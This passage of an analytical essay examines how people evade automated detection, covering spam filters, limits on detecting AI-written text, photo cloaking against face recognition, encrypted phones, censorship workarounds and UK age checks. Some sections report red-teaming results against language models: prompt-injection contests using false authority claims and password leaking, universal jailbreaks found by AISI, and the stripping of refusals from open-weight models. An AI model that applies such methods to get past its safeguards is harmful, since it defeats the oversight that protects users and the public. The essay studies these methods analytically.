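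Preparing for a particular method of attack helps mainly against that method. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, attackers won 13 of 45 and 10 of 45 contests before the change and none after it. In a scenario about leaking a password, they won 18 of 45 both before and after.

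### Speed of update

If an evader needs L days to find a method and the operator updates the detector every T days, the method works for T − L days out of every T. If L is 3 days and updates are monthly, the method works about 90% of the time. Weekly updates cut this to 57%, and updates every three days cut it to zero. Rate limits and delays also help the operator by making L longer.

This calculation assumes that every update makes the old method useless. Jain and colleagues tested how well methods carry over between models by recording the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replaying them against all three models. The replays worked in 67.2% of trials against the original model and in 11.8% against the other two. An updated detector probably resembles its old version more than one company's model resembles another's, so more than 11.8% of old methods would probably survive an ordinary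 update.

The direction of the change also mattered. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Simply switching to a different detector may therefore not stop a skilled evader. The 67.2% also shows that a method that has succeeded once can fail about a third of the time against the same system.

### Does either side win?

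Dalvi and colleagues' simulation suggests a cycle in which an alert operator does better than a careless one throughout. Early measurements from real spam filters look better for operators. Graham's filter in 2003 and Graham-Cumming's in 2006 (before he attacked it) both caught over 99% of spam, and the second wrongly blocked only 0.06% of legitimate messages. Both men tested on their own mail, and Graham was defending an idea he had popularised. Even so, several years of spammers' tricks had clearly not made these filters useless.

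Evaders can keep gaining even when the detection rate holds steady. A filter that catches 99.8% of spam lets through two of every 1,000 spam messages, or 20 of every 10,000. Spammers can therefore respond to a good filter by sending more, as long as sending is cheap.

Fraudsters may have to give something up when they adapt. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a paper that builds on Dalvi and colleagues' game, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that a huge payment attracts attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. This is an illustration rather than a measured result. If the switch works, the detector has failed to stop the fraud but has still slowed it, and each extra payment gives the bank another chance to notice.

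Spam is also an unusually favourable case for the operator, because recipients see every miss and can report it, which gives the operator examples for retraining. A 17-year-old who gets past an age check won't report the mistake, and neither will two people who exchange illegal images. The operator of such a system could look for misses by checking a random sample of the cases that passed, but this works badly when violations are rare. In the earlier example of 10 million checks with 100 violations, a detector that catches 90 leaves 10 misses among almost 10 million passed cases. Staff who checked 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

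## Repeated acts, stored records and later detection

A random check of cases the detector has passed seldom finds a miss, but an evader who keeps breaking the rule gives the detector a new chance each time. This is the best reply that defenders of enforcement have to the claim that skilled people can evade it. If each act carries a 2% chance of detection and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through 100 acts undetected is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. A detector that misses 98% of violations would therefore catch about 87% of the people who commit 100 of them.

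### When one success predicts the next

The 13% figure holds only if the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. They are not independent if a flaw in the detector helps the same evader every time, as it does for a 17-year-old whose age the software consistently overestimates.

Detection rates can also differ widely between evaders when the average is 2%. Suppose 90% of them use a method that the detector catches 0.2% of the time, and the other 10% use one that it catches 18.2% of the time. The average is still 2%, but about 74% of evaders now complete 100 acts undetected. For a given average, such differences can only raise the share who go undetected.

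The 13% figure can also be too high. An operator who links one person's acts may grow more suspicious with each one. If the chance of detection starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every act, only about one evader in 1,400 completes all 100 undetected. The operator may also find the blind spot and fix it. If a method is safe for 60 acts and then carries a 10% risk of detection on each later act, only about 1.5% of its users complete 100 acts undetected.

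If each act has a 2% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of 100 acts is detected can be anywhere from 2% to 100%, depending on how the acts are related. Most evasion studies report a success rate per attempt, which doesn't narrow this range. Narrowing it requires following the same evaders, or replaying the same methods, over many attempts.

### How much one text can reveal

Repetition can expose an evader even when no single act looks suspicious, because weak evidence from each act adds up. Researchers set out the mathematics of this in a dispute over whether software can tell machine-written text from human writing.

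Both sides use a measure called total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest difference, across all possible features, between how often a feature occurs in machine text and how often it occurs in human text. A feature can be anything that a text either has or lacks, however complicated. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

A detector flags texts that score above a threshold. Its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine texts. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

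Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The area equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text (counting ties as half). Guessing gives 1/2 and a perfect detector gives 1. For any detector that sees one text:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

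The formula follows from the shape of the graph. Guessing produces a diagonal line with an area of 1/2 below it. The best curve that the TV limit allows is the same diagonal raised by TV, which adds a strip of area TV. But a detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the part of the strip above that level must be subtracted. It is a right triangle with two sides of length TV, so its area is TV²/2. For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

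In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) expresses the same constraint as an error rate. If half of all texts are machine-written, the best possible detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of all texts, or 40% when TV is 0.2. Better software can approach this limit but can't beat it, because the limit comes from the overlap between human and machine texts.

The bound is certain, but nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human text and the text of a current language model. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that this distance shrinks as models improve. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it was smaller for larger models. Because real texts vary too much to compare directly, the researchers first sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. This discards most of the information in the text, which can make two sources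 look more alike but not more different.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested evasion by having software repeatedly reword machine-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). One detector looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output. At a 1% false alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. For a detector that doesn't rely on a watermark, the AUROC fell from 96.5% to 25.2%.

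At 25.2%, the detector did worse than guessing. It usually rated reworded machine text as more human than real human text. An operator who noticed this could reverse the scores and get 74.8%. By the formula, that requires a TV of at least 0.29, so the rewording defeated this detector but left the two kinds of text distinguishable.

### How much 200 texts can reveal

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an operator often has more than one text. Someone who wants to know whether a program runs a social media account can read all of its posts. Their argument has four steps:

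1. If the distance for one text is TV, some feature occurs in a share p of human texts and a share p + TV of machine texts.
2. The operator takes n texts from one source and counts how many have the feature. The expected count is np for a human and n(p + TV) for a machine, so the operator puts the threshold halfway between them.
3. An error requires the count to stray from its expected value by at least n × TV/2. If the texts are independent, a standard inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−n·TV²/2), for a human and for a machine.
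4. The detection rate is therefore at least 1 − e^(−n·TV²/2), and the false alarm rate is at most e^(−n·TV²/2).

The gap between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance between whole collections of n texts, so that distance must be at least:

1 − 2e^(−n·TV²/2)

With TV = 0.2 and n = 200, the exponent is −4, and the result is 1 − 2 × 0.018, or about 0.96. The table gives the guarantee for other numbers of texts. "None" means the formula gives a value below zero.

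| Texts from one source | Guaranteed distance if TV = 0.2 | Guaranteed distance if TV = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | None |
| 50 | 0.26 | None |
| 100 | 0.73 | None |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 800 | Over 0.999 | 0.96 |

Halving TV quadruples the number of texts the operator needs to detect a model. A model that writes more like a person therefore takes longer to detect, but it can still be detected eventually unless TV reaches zero.

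Chakraborty and colleagues put the new distance into the AUROC formula as if the best detector always reached the upper limit, but it does so only for some pairs of sources. Their conclusion still holds, because a distance of 0.96 guarantees the best detector an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also doesn't contradict the first result. As Schnell explains, the first result concerns what happens when two sources move closer together, while theirs concerns how much more a detector can gain from the remaining difference when it has more evidence.

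Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are less convincing than their proof. On collections of 500 human passages, the estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 58% to 97% when they compared six-word sequences instead of single words. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so two sets of human passages might have looked almost as different. In another test, the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it saw two passages instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 81%, so the way the pairs were built may have contributed to the increase. Rewording the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

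### Evaders who vary their behaviour

The proof requires the operator to know that all the texts come from one source. If an evader spreads 200 posts evenly over 20 accounts, each account has only ten, and the formula does not guarantee detection from ten posts. The operator would have to link the accounts for the guarantee to cover all 200.

The texts also have to be independent. If the 200 posts are 20 batches of ten near-copies, they provide about as much evidence as 20 posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to texts that depend on one another, measuring the strength of dependence from 0 (independent) to 1. For groups of ten texts and TV = 0.2, their inequality gives a guarantee only if the strength is below about 0.11, however many groups the operator collects.

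An evader can defeat the count by switching between tools. Suppose the feature appears in 50% of human texts, 70% of texts from one program and 30% of texts from another. An evader who alternates between the two programs will produce the feature in half of the texts, the same rate as human writers. The operator would have to find a different feature or notice that the posts fall into two groups.

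An evader can also mix violations with innocent acts. If a program writes only one post in ten and a person writes the rest, TV falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The operator then needs 20,000 posts to get the same guarantee that 200 gave before. Those 20,000 include 2,000 machine-written posts, so the evader gets ten times as many past the operator, but a person has to write the other 18,000. That may suit someone who posts a lot anyway, but it would be impractical for a spammer.

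Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. In the example where half of human texts have the feature and 70% of one program's texts do, the threshold for 200 posts is 120. An innocent writer who uses the feature 65% of the time would have about a 94% chance of reaching it, and collecting more posts from that writer would make a false alarm even more likely.

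### Photographs already online

Retrospective detection means finding a past violation by applying a newer method to stored records. Someone who has evaded detection 100 times may have left 100 records. If a new detector has an independent 5% chance of recognising each one, the chance that it misses them all is about 0.6%.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) is about people who want to avoid surveillance, whether or not they have broken any rule. Some companies copy photographs from the web, use them to build face recognition systems and sell access to the police. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. The changes are meant to make the company's software learn a misleading version of the face, so that it fails to recognise the person in an ordinary picture, such as one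 from a security camera. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021.

The user has to choose the alteration before posting and can't change a picture that the company has already copied. The company can choose its software later, in response to the alteration.

The researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They took 20 of these people one at a time, altered every picture that the person had supposedly posted, and then tested the software on unaltered ones. An ordinary recognition model failed on 8% of pictures of unprotected people and on 55% to 77% of pictures of protected people, depending on the tool. So the tools worked against a company that took no countermeasures.

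The researchers then took the company's role, running the tools on pictures of half the celebrities and training the model to treat altered and unaltered pictures of the same person alike. The model's error rate for protected people fell to a level no higher than the average user's. This required only access to the tools, which anyone could use.

A company could also wait for better software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021. But it also failed against several older models that its designers hadn't targeted, so its age can't be the main reason it failed. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, a month after MagFace, failed against it too. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey and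 CLIP both date from January 2021.

These results show that the protection often fails against a different model, even one that isn't newer. A separate test on pictures of ordinary objects gives better evidence about the effect of time. Alterations designed to fool four leading models of 2015 also fooled other models of that period, but had almost no effect on much later ones. Whether the model is newer hardly matters to the user, because the company needs only one model, at any time, that the old alteration doesn't fool.

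Switching to a better photo-altering tool gave little protection to people who had already posted pictures altered with an older one. The updated version of Fawkes made the Celeb1M face recognition model fail on every picture of a protected person, but the failure rate was only 6% when half of the person's pictures carried the old alteration and half the new one. Even one unaltered picture online greatly weakened the protection, and most people have some from before these tools existed. Those pictures can still be used to identify them years later, because faces change slowly enough that software trained on pictures of a 20-year-old can reliably recognise the same person at 30.

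The experiments may have been easier than real life for the company, because they used curated pictures and only one person at a time was trying to evade it. In other ways they favoured the user. The pictures were already aligned and of a fixed size, so the alterations didn't have to survive whatever processing a real company applies first. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also counted the software as successful only when its first choice was right, whereas a police officer might be content with a list of 50 candidates.

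When people change their appearance in front of the camera, the order of moves reverses, because the operator has to commit to a detector first and the evader can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this gives the evader an advantage. That advantage ends if the operator keeps the footage and later reviews it with a better detector.

Later detection is not always possible or useful. An age check that deletes each photograph leaves nothing to re-examine. If the site kept the photographs, re-examining them in 2029 might show that a visitor in 2026 was 17, but by then the visitor would be an adult and the site would have no reason to keep them out. A new detector that searches a large archive for rare violations will also wrongly flag some innocent people, as it would when checking new cases.

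### When evaders share a tool

A method that only one person uses gives the operator few chances to discover it. If 1,000 people each use the same method once, and each use has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing how it works, the operator has about a 63% chance of finding out, and one fix then stops all 1,000. Anyone who argues that skilled people will pass their methods on to everyone else has to account for this.

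A shared tool can also reveal who has used it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained software to recognise photographs that Fawkes or LowKey had altered. It found 99.8% of them, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged had been altered. On the web, where altered photographs are rare, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong. Still, the researchers warn that using such tools to avoid attention might attract the interest of the police.

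The FBI went further and supplied the tool. In 2018 it closed Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. With the Australian Federal Police, it then secretly ran a replacement called ANOM until June 2021. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that criminal distributors, who didn't know who was behind the phones, sold more than 12,000 of them to over 300 groups in more than 100 countries. A server collected a copy of every message, and the FBI catalogued more than 27 million. Encryption didn't protect the users, because each message carried the information needed to decrypt it, according to Lawfare's *Legal Tetris and the FBI's ANOM Program*.

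Buyers of ANOM phones relied on reputation. According to the AFP's *Operation Ironside*, a customer had to know a criminal to get one, and well-known figures in organised crime vouched for the phones. Some sellers took an interest in security, and one later admitted in a plea agreement that he had promoted ANOM's security features and told other distributors about weaknesses in rival products.

The closure of other encrypted networks drove evaders to ANOM, which was secretly run by law enforcement. Demand for ANOM rose after European police broke up EncroChat, a competing network, in July 2020, and rose again after American authorities closed Sky Global in March 2021. Moving to ANOM increased the operator's coverage, whereas moving to other services in the Australian social media example reduced it.

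The AFP's *Operation Ironside third anniversary* reports 1,659 active devices and 19.37 million messages in Australia, or almost 11,700 messages per device. A user who had sent thousands of messages without trouble might reasonably have thought the phone was safe, but police had access to all of them and were choosing when to act. Police made their first arrests within a year and kept the network running. Evaders who judge a method by whether they have been punished yet can't tell whether they escaped detection or the operator detected them and hasn't acted.

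Stored messages continued to lead to new cases after the network closed. Prosecutors counted 800 arrests in June 2021 and about 1,200 by February 2025, when the U.S. Attorney's Office published *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. Eight of the 17 distributors charged in San Diego had been extradited by then, and all eight had pleaded guilty. In July 2026, a former lawyer in Perth received four years and four months for attempting to obstruct justice through encrypted messages with members of a motorcycle gang (AFP's *Former Perth lawyer sentenced for Operation Ironside offences* (2026)). In August, a man in Sydney received eleven and a half years for his part in importing 498 kg of methamphetamine, according to World Border Security Congress' *Operation Ironside*.

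Even so, 1,200 arrests for more than 12,000 devices is about one arrest for every ten devices. In Australia, police had charged 392 people by June 2024, or about one for every four active devices. These ratios are rough, because one person may have used several phones and some of those arrested may have had none. But police could read every message on the network, so most of the shortfall probably reflects the difficulty of acting on what they read. Investigators had to identify the person behind each device, build a case that would stand up in court, and find a country willing to make the arrest.

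ANOM is also an extreme case because the police controlled the tool from the start. Their success doesn't show that they can read messages on a network somebody else built. The acting US attorney said the aim was to "shatter any confidence" in the encrypted phone industry, which gave his office a reason to make every such product sound unsafe. ANOM's customers bought their protection from people they trusted and couldn't easily inspect it. Someone who could examine the software or build a replacement would have been in a better position.

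## Skill, cost and deterrence

Few people have both the skill to build their own encrypted phone network and a criminal use for it. The number of people who evade a system therefore depends on whether evasion is possible, what it is worth to them, and how much money, effort and risk it involves.

### When evasion is worth the trouble

In his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain from an offence with what they expect to lose. For an evader, the comparison looks like this:

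evade if: benefit > cost of evasion + (chance of a sanction × penalty)

The cost of evasion includes money, time and the effort of learning a method. The chance of a sanction is the product of coverage, detection rate and rate of action, all measured for someone who uses that method. Suppose a violation is worth £40 to someone, evasion takes £5 worth of effort, and there is a 10% chance of a £200 fine. The effort and the expected fine of £20 add up to £25, which is less than £40, so this person evades. Technical skill lowers the cost and usually the chance of a sanction too, but it doesn't make anyone want to break the rule.

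An operator could stop this person by doubling the chance of a sanction to 20% or by doubling the fine to £400. Either change raises the right-hand side to £45. But in his 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Becker had already reported that people with experience of the courts believed certainty matters more, which he showed would imply that offenders like risk. A 20% chance of losing £200 and a 10% chance of losing £400 both cost £40 on average. Someone who likes risk prefers the second gamble, so raising the chance of a sanction deters that person more than raising the fine. A simpler explanation is that punishment often comes months after the offence, and people give distant losses less weight.

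This is good news for automated enforcement, which can check far more cases than police officers can but often imposes mild penalties. Where there is no penalty, as in most age checks, the comparison becomes:

try if: chance of success × benefit > cost of trying

If getting in is worth £10 to a teenager and half of all attempts succeed, trying makes sense whenever it takes less than £5 worth of effort.

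People also differ in how much they want what a rule forbids, so a weak obstacle can stop most of them and a much stronger one may stop very few more. Suppose 1,000 people want to visit a blocked website, and a visit is worth £2 to 900 of them and £50 to the other 100. An obstacle that takes £3 worth of effort to get round stops the 900, but raising the effort to £40 stops nobody else.

### Slowing down for a camera

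A driver who knows where a speed camera is can brake before it and speed up afterwards, which takes no technical skill. Cameras still appear to prevent crashes. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths*, a systematic review of 35 studies, found that crashes near cameras fell by 8% to 49% after installation. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%.

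These before-and-after comparisons of the same places may overstate the cameras' effect. Authorities often install a camera where there has recently been an unusual number of crashes, and such numbers tend to fall on their own. But injury crashes still fell by 8% to 50% relative to control sites. The reviewers concluded that cameras clearly help, but that the studies were too varied and their methods too weak to estimate the overall size of the effect.

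Speed cameras cut the share of vehicles speeding by 14% to 65% relative to controls, so at least a third of the speeding remained even in the best result. Drivers who slow down only for the camera evade the fine, but they still do what the road authority wanted at a place where it expected crashes. Studies of wider areas also found 9% to 35% fewer crashes, which suggests that cameras don't simply move crashes further along the road.

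A modest obstacle can also be enough to deter speeding, because most drivers gain little from it and few would go to much trouble to evade enforcement just to arrive two minutes earlier.

### Free access to an uncensored internet

China's national firewall blocks many foreign news sites and social networks, but a VPN can get past it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether giving people this access is enough to undo the censorship. They gave some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, left others with the usual restrictions, and followed them for 18 months. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved 1,400 students, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media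 changes Chinese views* puts the number at 1,800.

Chen and Yang removed almost all the cost of evasion for students. But the students saw little benefit in blocked news, so free access alone did not lead them to look for politically sensitive information.

For four months, some of the students given access could also earn about $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, these students spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than those who had received only access, according to a research summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

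A few extra minutes a week had surprisingly large effects. The American Economic Association reports that the students knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan to leave China. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured.

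The benefit in Becker's comparison can therefore change. Many students didn't want foreign news until they had read some, and then almost a quarter paid for it. A censor needs only a weak barrier if people never develop an interest in what it blocks. Chen and Yang also found that students passed on little of what they learned to others. A simple model based on both results suggests that Chinese censorship might survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Beijing students may not be typical of those citizens, but they are educated and used to computers, so they probably didn't lack interest because they lacked ability.

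### The day China blocked Instagram

The same firewall worked much less well against people already using a service. In late September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked the photo-sharing site Instagram. According to Lantern's summary of Hobbs and Roberts's paper *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, 53% of previously active users, or millions of people, kept using Instagram through evasion tools.

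VPN users in China didn't need to know how the firewall worked. One app, VPN Express, rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in one day. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that by 30 September, four of the country's 50 most popular free apps were VPNs. Users of one discussion forum at one point posted several new VPN tutorials every minute.

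The VPNs that some citizens used to get around the block on the photo-sharing site also let them reach other sites that the government had blocked for years. On the day of the block, the number of Twitter users posting from mainland China rose by about 30%, and the number of new accounts created rose by more than 600%. Hobbs and Roberts found that people who had shown no interest in politics began to discuss the protests and engage with activists.

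The firewall still deterred many people. Only about 0.026% of Chinese internet users were on Twitter before the Instagram block, although VPNs were available to them. On the measure that shows 53% of Instagram's active users staying, the other 47% gave up an established habit, at least temporarily, rather than install a VPN app.

### VPNs and the British age checks

On 25 July 2025, the UK began requiring many online services, including pornography sites, to use effective age checks. VPN use immediately rose, from about 650,000 daily users before that date to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom in The Independent. In July 2026 Ofcom published a new estimate of 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the checks, according to RIA Novosti's *В Великобритании удвоился спрос на VPN* (2026).

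The two sets of figures start from very different estimates for the same period, probably because Ofcom counted different things, so they don't show growth from 900,000 to 2.2 million. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* confirms that the first set uses data from the company Apptopia. In that set, estimated use in November was 38% above the starting level. In the later set, estimated use in 2026 was 83% above the starting level. Both sets suggest that much of the increase lasted.

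Neither shows who the new users were. Some may have been adults who were entitled to visit a site but didn't want to show it their face or passport. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), which the UK government commissioned from BMG Research, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 and found that 39% had got past an age check at least once. Another 14% had tried and failed. The table gives each method as a share of all children surveyed, who could report more than one. The last row is calculated from the survey's figures.

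| What the child reported | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Chose a site, app or game because it had no age check | 37% |
| Chose one because its check was easy to get round | 34% |
| Got past a check by pretending to be someone else | 24% |
| Got past a check by appearing to be in another country | 10% |
| Got past a check by some other method | 8% |
| Got past a check with altered images or a disguise | About 1.4% |

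The most common pretence was a false date of birth, which works only on sites that don't check it. Almost none of this resembles an attack on a learned detector. The children reported their own behaviour, and some may have hidden or exaggerated what they did, but the difference between 37% and 1.4% is too large for that to matter much.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes circumvention as apparently low, but that finding and BMG Research's 39% mostly concern different checks. BMG Research included tick boxes and typed birth dates, whereas Ofcom was writing about stronger methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents.

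Ofcom also measured behaviour directly, by tracking the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, often too short to get past the opening page. About half of the children who visited such sites went only to ones with age checks. The others found sites without checks, often through a search engine. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub before the rules took effect and went to 25 different sites afterwards.

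Estimated daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third. Part of that drop is probably not real, because the data leave out people whose VPN was already running when they started browsing. Adults account for another part. Ofcom cites a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, in which 47% of the adults questioned said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. A modest obstacle deters lawful users for the same reason it deters violators, so the checks may have unintentionally kept away adults who were allowed to visit but disliked being checked.

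### What separates the cases

Technical ability explains little of the difference between these results. The Beijing students had a free, working tool and mostly ignored the news they could reach with it. Instagram's users had to find their own tool, and about half did. As the Open Technology Fund points out, they could have downloaded a VPN earlier but had no reason to until Instagram was blocked.

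Instagram users were already in the habit of using the site. Someone who has never read a blocked newspaper doesn't miss it, but an Instagram user who is cut off loses contact with friends and years of photographs. Another photo-sharing site is a poor replacement because the friends aren't there. Pornography sites are much easier to replace, so many people in the UK could respond to an age check by going to another site, without needing a VPN.

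A sudden block gives many people the same problem on the same day. They look for a solution together, and whoever finds one can share it while the others are still interested. If a government blocks a service before it becomes popular, few people lose something they want back. Demand for ways around censorship can also rise suddenly when no familiar service has been blocked. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the pandemic led people to bypass the firewall for news about the crisis, which also exposed them to other censored topics.

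The availability of ready-made tools determines how many of the people who want to evade a restriction can do so. In both China in 2014 and the UK in 2025, people could get round the restriction by downloading an app. If they had needed to write one, very few would have evaded it, even if just as many had wanted to. Australian children could download the same kind of app, but most of those with social media accounts had kept at least one account, so they had little reason to use such an app.

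### How one expert's work reaches everyone else

If it takes one expert to find a method and anyone can use the resulting tool, the cost per evader is:

cost per user = cost of development ÷ number of users + effort of using the tool

A tool that takes £50,000 to develop costs 50p per user if 100,000 people use it, plus a minute or two each to install it, but £2,500 per user if only 20 people do. The skill of the average evader can therefore be a poor guide to the number of evaders.

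Most of the children in the British survey had to work out little for themselves. BMG Research found that only 21% of those who had got past an age check had worked out how on their own, while 59% had learned from friends or others their own age and 18% from online videos. Of the children using a VPN, 43% had a parent who paid for it and 36% used a free one.

Operators can respond by disabling the shared tool. If they do this every month, its developers have to spend the money again every month. In the example, that costs each user another 50p if the tool has 100,000 users, and another £2,500 if it has 20. Disabling a tool is therefore much more effective against a small group with a specialised tool than against a popular product, unless the popular product stops working permanently.

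VPNs are especially hard to remove because most of the people who pay for them aren't evading anything. Companies use them to protect their networks, and British children most often gave privacy as their reason for using one. These users pay for the development of VPNs, and a ban would mainly hurt them. The UK is no longer considering a ban and has told platforms to detect and prevent attempts to get round age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*. China has been more willing to inconvenience VPN users. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese app store to comply with government licensing rules. Removing apps mostly affects new users, because people who have already installed a tool can often keep using it.

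### Ten minutes and seven hours

The effort needed to evade enforcement is usually hard to measure, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured it for the safeguards on AI systems. Developers train these systems to refuse dangerous requests, and some add separate software that monitors conversations for harmful content. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past these safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

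The experts took much longer to get past the safeguards on the newer system, which is progress that this result doesn't show. In two tests that used requests for help with biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly fortyfold. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

Much of the increase reflects the need to invent a new attack on the second system, whereas on the first the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. Someone with no particular skill might have copied the first attack, but the second required original work, at least until its inventor told others about it.

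Seven hours of one expert's time still costs less than a day's pay. That would put off casually curious people, but a well-funded group could easily afford it. The jailbreak also only gets the evader the model's answers, and AISI did not test in this comparison whether those answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. Biological misuse is among the best defended areas, and AISI usually found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. Basic, widely available methods worked against some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer put into its defences.

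An operator can fix a jailbreak only in a system it still controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a private copy. Users can cheaply strip out its refusals and switch off the monitoring software, and the developer cannot repair their copies.

### What delay is worth

If someone will eventually defeat every safeguard, a stronger one mainly gives defenders more time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or foresee a dangerous capability and when malicious people can make practical use of it. For example, if a new model could find flaws in common software, a delay of a few months would let the software's owners fix many of them first.

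Safeguards on a closed AI model can delay evaders only until an open model has the same abilities. Reaching a given level of ability costs less over time, and AISI reports outside estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading model might therefore delay evaders by about half a year, and longer only if open models fall further behind or their developers find a way to leave the dangerous knowledge out.

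Other kinds of enforcement can largely succeed by delaying people. An age limit only postpones access, so a check that keeps a child out from 12 until 15 has achieved much of its purpose even if the child then gets past it. In the British survey, 6% of 11- and 12-year-olds had got past a check by appearing to be in another country, compared with 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds. Younger children may be less able to do this or less interested in the restricted content, and either would make it easier to delay their access.

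Delay is worth much less when a single success is permanent. Once someone copies and publishes a secret file, the months during which the safeguard held are of little use to anyone who wanted the file kept secret.

### AI assistance on both sides

A capable AI model could work as a packaged tool that adapts itself to each new system, so evaders would need neither skill nor a skilled friend. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's contests, the attacking language models sometimes succeeded without a human expert's guidance. A computer can also keep trying for longer than most people would.

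AISI has better evidence that models can replace expertise in general. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. Any estimate of the effect on evasion is a guess, because no one has published an equivalent study. Such a study would measure how many hours novices take to defeat the same safeguard with and without an AI assistant.

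AI probably makes little difference where evasion is already easy. A child who can get past an age check by typing a false date of birth gains nothing from an expert assistant. AI could make much more difference to tasks like AISI's second test, where the main requirement was seven hours of a specialist's time. But the operator can also use AI to attack its own system before release and fix the weaknesses it finds, much as Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik used a language model to help train their detector.

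Website operators have also begun to rent tools such as facial age estimation, so they do not need to employ anyone who understands the technology. Among the services Ofcom examined, the median price was about 6p per check, and set-up costs were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds. All but one of the pornography services relied entirely on outside suppliers, and facial age estimation accounted for 68% of the checks their users completed.

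Services did not always use facial age estimation well. Ofcom looked at five social media services that offered it to control access to adult content. Four had set no challenge age above 18, so they probably let in many 17-year-olds. Ofcom's guidance already recommended setting one, which requires no new technology.

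## What a detector can and cannot guarantee

Raising the challenge age lets fewer 17-year-olds through, but it can't guarantee that none will pass. Computer scientists have proved that some guarantees about detectors are impossible and that others hold only within narrow limits.

### Why no program can detect every virus

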